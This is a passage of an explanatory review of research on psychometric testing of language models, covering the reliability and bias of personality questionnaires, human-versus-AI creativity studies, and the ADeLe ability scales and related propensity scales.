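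The newest models in this study included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, with an average bias of 0.23 compared with 0.48, but more biased than the average person, at 0.09. Ten proprietary models are too few to say whether they differ from one another mainly in trait or in bias.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, used a much larger sample of 244 models from 49 families. They first checked whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires were suitable for describing a model, and found that only items adapted for models, not the original human ones, were good enough. They then gave the best questionnaire to all 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits correlated with each other at 0.92 or more, making them practically one trait. Comparisons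 of models before and after instruction tuning suggested that this training pushes scores in the socially desirable direction, so the merged trait may reflect little more than how much a model sounds like a good assistant.

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores do not measure an equivalent of human personality in language models. Bias may have been so dominant in the other study because models hardly differ in personality, and their 3% figure is also consistent with that explanation.

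### Do the scores predict behaviour?

A questionnaire with these faults could still be useful if its scores predicted how a model will treat its users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this with eight open models, the newest from the Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. They used 104 real queries that people had put to chatbots, advice columns or online forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues calculated each model's probability of giving each reply, then ranked the five traits by the probability of the replies associated with them.

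The traits ranked in similar orders on the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a ten-item version of it, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. But the ranking from the replies correlated at only 0.26 with the ranking from the longer questionnaire and 0.11 with the ranking from the shorter one. The replies still have some use as a measure, because people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with.

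A ranking of five traits is very little data, however, and the results for single models are erratic. The correlation with the longer questionnaire was 0.90 for the larger Qwen 3 model and −0.50 for the smaller one. The models also didn't write the five preset replies to each query. Song and colleagues partly addressed this by sampling ten replies from each model for every query. The most probable preset reply typically ranked fourth out of the fifteen, so the preset replies were at least plausible. I would trust the figure for any one model much less than the average gap between questionnaires and replies, which remained when the probabilities were scored a different way.

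Questionnaire items also make it obvious what they measure. When Song and colleagues reworded items to hide the trait, models answered items on the same trait less consistently. Memorisation may add to the problem, since the best-known questionnaires and their scoring keys are public and probably in the training data. Meyer and colleagues suggest memorisation as a reason why models showed less bias on personality tests than on risk tests (0.30 against 0.51), but they did not test for it.

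Personas do not necessarily make the scores more useful. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that 11 models with persona prompts had average Big Five alphas of 0.79 to 0.86, about the same as people's, but that their scores correlated with behaviour at only about 0.06 to 0.07. The paper attributes the low correlations to a mismatch between the Big Five and the behavioural tasks, which may be right, because broad traits predict single acts only weakly in people too. Even so, a correlation of 0.07 is too weak to forecast what a chatbot will do.

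Questionnaire scores probably predicted social media posts so well because an adjective like "talkative" gives a model instructions for writing a post, but not for most other tasks. Song and colleagues found a similar limit with demographic personas. The personas changed questionnaire answers roughly the way real people's answers differ, but they did not produce the same changes in the probabilities of replies to everyday queries.

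### How far do the findings conflict?

The two sides mostly analyse different sources of variation. Serapio-García and colleagues compared personas within one model, while Meyer and colleagues compared models that had no persona. Both can be right about the same models. Imagine two models, A and B, that answer extraversion items as follows:

| | A: ordinary items | A: reverse-keyed items | B: ordinary items | B: reverse-keyed items |
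|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing an extravert | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Playing an introvert | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| No persona | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Within each model, the extravert's trait estimate is 4.5 and the introvert's is 1.5, so the questionnaire separates the personas perfectly, and their scores differ only because of the trait. Without a persona, both models have a trait estimate of 3.5, and their scores differ only because of bias, since B adds 0.4 to every answer. Which comparison matters depends partly on whether a persona counts as a separate respondent.

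Meyer and colleagues want researchers to re-examine the reliability figures in earlier work, including the study that Sun co-wrote. The criticism is weaker for that study's main questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, because roughly half of its items are reverse-keyed. A habit of agreeing would therefore have lowered GPT-4o's alphas, but they were at least 0.95.

Research that uses personas in place of real people poses a more direct challenge. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that simulated respondents from a Qwen model contradicted themselves on opposing personality statements at a rate of 0.24, compared with 0.08 for people. The same model had come closest to the overall distribution of human answers on another Big Five dataset. Evidently, not every model plays every kind of persona consistently.

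The defenders can reply that they made only a limited claim. The abstract of *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* restricts it to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations", and several of the 18 models failed. Serapio-García told St John's College that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks, and warned against "blindly trusting survey instruments". Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) left out the conditions and said that chatbots' "personality can be reliably tested and precisely shaped", which goes well beyond the evidence. GPT-4o passed the checks with 50 biographies and questionnaires in English. Anyone who wants to report a personality score for a newer model, or for a chatbot with no persona, has to run the checks again.

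## What should be used in place of human questionnaires?

Researchers who accept that human questionnaires often fail on language models disagree about what to do. Some would keep the questionnaires but validate them for models. Others would use human tests only to compare people with AI. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues want evaluators to stop using human tests and build tests specifically for AI. Stillwell doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. His 2023 preprint with Wang and Sun allows both adapted human tests and new ones. His later studies with Sun compare people with AI on creative tasks and measure AI abilities on purpose-built scales.

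### Validating a human test

Anyone who wants to keep a human questionnaire has to show that its items work in models as they do in people. Sühr and colleagues write the answer to item $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the respondent's trait, $\lambda_i$ is the item's loading (how far the answer moves when the trait moves by one point), $\alpha_i$ is its baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Suppose "Start conversations" has a loading of 0.8 in people and 0.1 in models. A two-point difference in extraversion would then change a person's answer by 1.6 points but a model's by only 0.2, so the item would reveal little about the model. If the loadings matched but the baseline were 0.4 higher in models, researchers could still compare models with each other. But a model would look more extraverted than an equally extraverted person.

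Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, think the problem is more fundamental than the items. In their account, a human personality trait is internal, stable over time and consistent across situations. It also distinguishes individuals, influences behaviour and usefully summarises what a person is like. They reviewed the evidence on each of these six characteristics and concluded that models do not fully meet any of them.

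That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the evidence on stability over time and on behaviour was mixed or inconclusive, so models have not clearly failed those two criteria. Zierahn and colleagues also count a model's readiness to adopt a persona against its consistency, but it matters more whether the model stays consistent when nobody gives it a role. The effects of paraphrasing the questions are discouraging on that point. Zierahn and colleagues do accept that personality tests could provide terms for describing how a chatbot comes across to its users, if researchers check that the tests are valid for that purpose.

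### The case for stopping

Sühr and colleagues ask readers to imagine a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but if it is 0, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. A personality questionnaire also always produces a score, and even a model that tends to agree with everything can get an ordinary-looking one. A "human-like" profile is therefore poor evidence that a model has a personality, because that result was likely whether or not it had one.

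Sühr and colleagues think validation might not be enough, even if the factor loadings matched. Personality theory describes creatures with bodies and social lives, so describing the regularities in a model's behaviour may require entirely different traits. Anxiety may mean nothing for a model, and models may vary in ways that people don't. Sühr and colleagues also worry that human test scores encourage misplaced trust in models. They mention three American lawyers who cited fake cases generated by an AI, but give no evidence that a bar exam score had misled the lawyers.

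The argument against inferring human traits is strong, but it doesn't show that evaluators should stop using human tests. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, and Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody has settled what the population of language models is. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on the same few base models. Without a defined population, a conventional test written for AI would be hard to calibrate too.

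Giving people and models the same tests also has a practical use, because an employer deciding whether to give a job to a person or an AI needs to see both attempt the same work. *Position* accepts that comparing scores on human tests can give insight into what models can do, so the demand in its title goes further than its argument supports. It also warns that a comparison between people and models on one task may not hold on another, which is a good reason to use many tasks.

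### Scoring what a model produces

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used thirteen tasks in *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans*. Stillwell was a corresponding author and Wang a co-author. The tasks, all in Chinese, covered divergent thinking (coming up with many ideas), problem solving and creative writing. One asked for ways to keep warm on a desert island, another for improvements to a bicycle, and another for an advert for a robot that keeps elderly people company.

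The human sample was 467 applicants to a master's programme in China, who took the test as part of the admissions process and so had good reason to try. Each applicant took one of two sets of tasks. The models were the spring 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude, Qwen and SparkDesk. Five trained judges rated each answer without knowing who or what had written it. For the desert island tasks, for example, they rated novelty and usefulness separately, and the researchers multiplied the two scores.

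On average, the models ranked at the 46th percentile of the human participants. Claude and GPT-4 did best, at the 52nd, and GPT-3.5 did worst, at the 37th. The models scored above the human median in divergent thinking (55th) and problem solving (59th), but only at the 25th percentile in creative writing.

Sun and colleagues then asked how many people a model could match if a user asked it the same question ten times. They pooled the ten answers with those of a random group of people, picked out the ten best, and varied the size of the group until the people and the model contributed equally to the top ten. That took 8 people for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4 and Claude. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can’t handle creative tasks* (2024) led with this result, but it is less striking than it sounds, because ten answers would match ten people if the model's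 answers were exactly as good and as varied as people's. Beyond the first ten, it took about two more answers to match one more person.

This method avoids several faults of self-report. The researchers didn't ask the models whether they were imaginative, so a habit of agreeing could not raise their scores. The tasks did not involve parties or friends, and the researchers knew of no existing data on the tasks that models could have memorised. But using human judges creates other problems. One panel rated the people's answers and an early set from GPT-3.5, and a second panel rated all the models' answers. If the second panel was more generous, the models' ranks are too high. Both panels rated the early GPT-3.5 answers, so comparing those ratings is one way to check.

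### AI teams and the variety of ideas

The 2024 scores are now out of date. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, report a much larger advantage for newer models. Stillwell and Sun were the corresponding authors. The study compared 341 ideas from 114 human teams with 4,541 from teams of AI agents, most of which ran on GPT-4.1 or OpenAI's o3. The six problems included plastic waste and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Human teams had up to 12 minutes for each problem.

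The AI teams averaged 0.297 on creativity (novelty times usefulness) and the human teams averaged 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference came from novelty, where the AI teams scored 0.532 and the human teams scored 0.309. Their usefulness scores were about the same.

Teamwork explains only a small part of the gap. Single models averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, at least 0.10 higher than human teams, and the best team arrangement for each model added only 0.04 to 0.06. The judging method also complicates the comparison. To hide differences in style, the researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase every idea into about 100 words, and the judges saw only the paraphrase. This stopped judges from rewarding polished prose, but GPT-4.1 may have conveyed AI ideas more faithfully than human ones.

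In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (July 2026), Dong and Yakura reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, then had GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 write metaphors as personas based on those people. To measure variety, they converted each metaphor into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated how similar it was to the average of the others.

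Every simulated set of metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the sets from people who had received ideas from GPT-4o. The most varied simulation, from Claude, reached 75.3% of the variety that people achieved without AI. Raising the temperature increased variety up to a point, but at the highest setting about one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish.

The two results are compatible because the studies define "collective creativity" differently. Sun and colleagues counted top-rated ideas, whereas Dong and Yakura measured how much ideas differed, and their judges never rated the simulated metaphors for quality. A company that needs one good slogan can use a model that produces ten versions of the same clever idea, but that sameness is a bigger problem for a company that wants to explore a new market. Sun and colleagues also found that models' answers resembled each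 other more than people's did. Dong and Yakura based their "cannot" on three models and one short writing task, so it may not last, but a high creativity score doesn't guarantee a wide range of ideas.

### Ability scales built for AI

Creative tasks work for both people and models, but evaluators also want to know what a model can do on tasks nobody has tried yet. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued against reusing human intelligence tests for this, because developers can study the puzzles and program in the solutions. It recommended using the lessons of psychometrics to design new tests.

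ADeLe ("AI evaluation with demand levels") is the most developed attempt at a replacement that Stillwell has joined. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) first described it in the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, on which Sun was an author. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, with Stillwell also among the authors. The method has four steps.

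1. Define the scales. There are 18, of which eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two record how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale has a written rubric that runs from level 0 (the task doesn't need this at all) to level 5 and above, with example tasks at every level.
2. Annotate the tasks. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved behind her back may need level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, at 0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement.
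3. Build the model's ability profile. The model answers the questions, and for each scale the researchers plot its success rate against the level. They use only questions on which no other demand is higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences.
4. Predict success on new questions. For each model, the researchers train a statistical predictor on the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard a question is to guess. The predictor then estimates the model's chance of success on a question from its annotations alone.

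Fixed rubrics avoid the population problem that concerns Sühr and colleagues. In ordinary item response theory, a question's difficulty depends on which test-takers answered it, so the scale can shift when new models are added. A fixed rubric sets the difficulty regardless of who takes the test. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower this to below 40%, while its ability score would stay at 4.3.

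They measured predictive accuracy with a statistic called AUROC. It is the chance that the predictor rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages for 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, were:

| Predictor | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
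| Llama model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The scales' advantage appears on unfamiliar material, where Wang and colleagues had said constructs should help. But 0.75 is far from certainty, and prediction was worse for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, at 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and suggest extending the scales to level 10. Microsoft's *ADeLe* advertises "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o's AUROC on new tasks was 0.85.

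The annotations also show what existing benchmarks measure. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to test with those they do test, and gave each benchmark a validity score. The best, SciBench, scored 40%, and nine scored 0%. The scores match the number of abilities both claimed and measured, divided by the number either claimed or measured. The standard is strict because a benchmark must cover a range of levels of an ability to count as measuring it. If every question needs about the same amount of reasoning, the benchmark doesn't count as measuring reasoning, even though answering the questions requires it.

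According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the study also shows that AI can reason "only to a point". That was true of the 15 models tested, which did worse as tasks became more demanding. But o1 was the strongest of them, and developers have since released far more capable systems, so the finding doesn't set a limit on today's AI. It still helps explain why researchers disagreed, because one model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a hard one.

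### Tendencies and functions

None of the 18 scales measures personality or values, so ADeLe cannot replace a Big Five questionnaire. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add such scales. One difficulty is that a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless, whereas more reasoning ability is nearly always better.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, address this with an "ideal band". (Sun is an author, Stillwell is not.) Consider a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. If $\theta$ is the model's risk aversion and the band runs from $b_l$ to $b_u$, then

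$$P(\text{correct}) = A \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_l)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u-\theta)}}$$

where $a$ sets how steep the edges are and $A$ makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band. For a band from −3 to 1, with $a$ at about 1.65, a model at −1 always chooses correctly. At 1, its chance is about 54%, and at 3 it is about 4%. The model never has to describe itself, because its tendency shows in its mistakes.

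Adding scales for extraversion, risk aversion and overconfident answering to the ability scales has so far improved predictions only slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models on six ordinary benchmarks, and AUROC rose by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen and hardly at all on familiar ones. This is unsurprising, because a model's extraversion should rarely matter on exam questions. A fairer trial would use long conversations or tasks that involve working with people. Because the term "extraversion" comes from human psychology, researchers also need to show that the scale predicts sociable behaviour elsewhere.

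Zierahn and colleagues would drop labels such as "agreeable" for most purposes and instead evaluate a model's function, such as how different response styles affect people's work with it. For a tutoring chatbot, an evaluator might count how often it gives in when a pupil insists on a wrong answer. This count measures behaviour that directly affects the pupil, whereas an agreeableness score would first have to be shown to predict that behaviour. But the count may not predict whether the same chatbot would give in to a patient who insists on the wrong dose. To predict that without a second test, the evaluator would need evidence of a tendency that carries over from pupils to patients, which is what psychologists mean by a trait.
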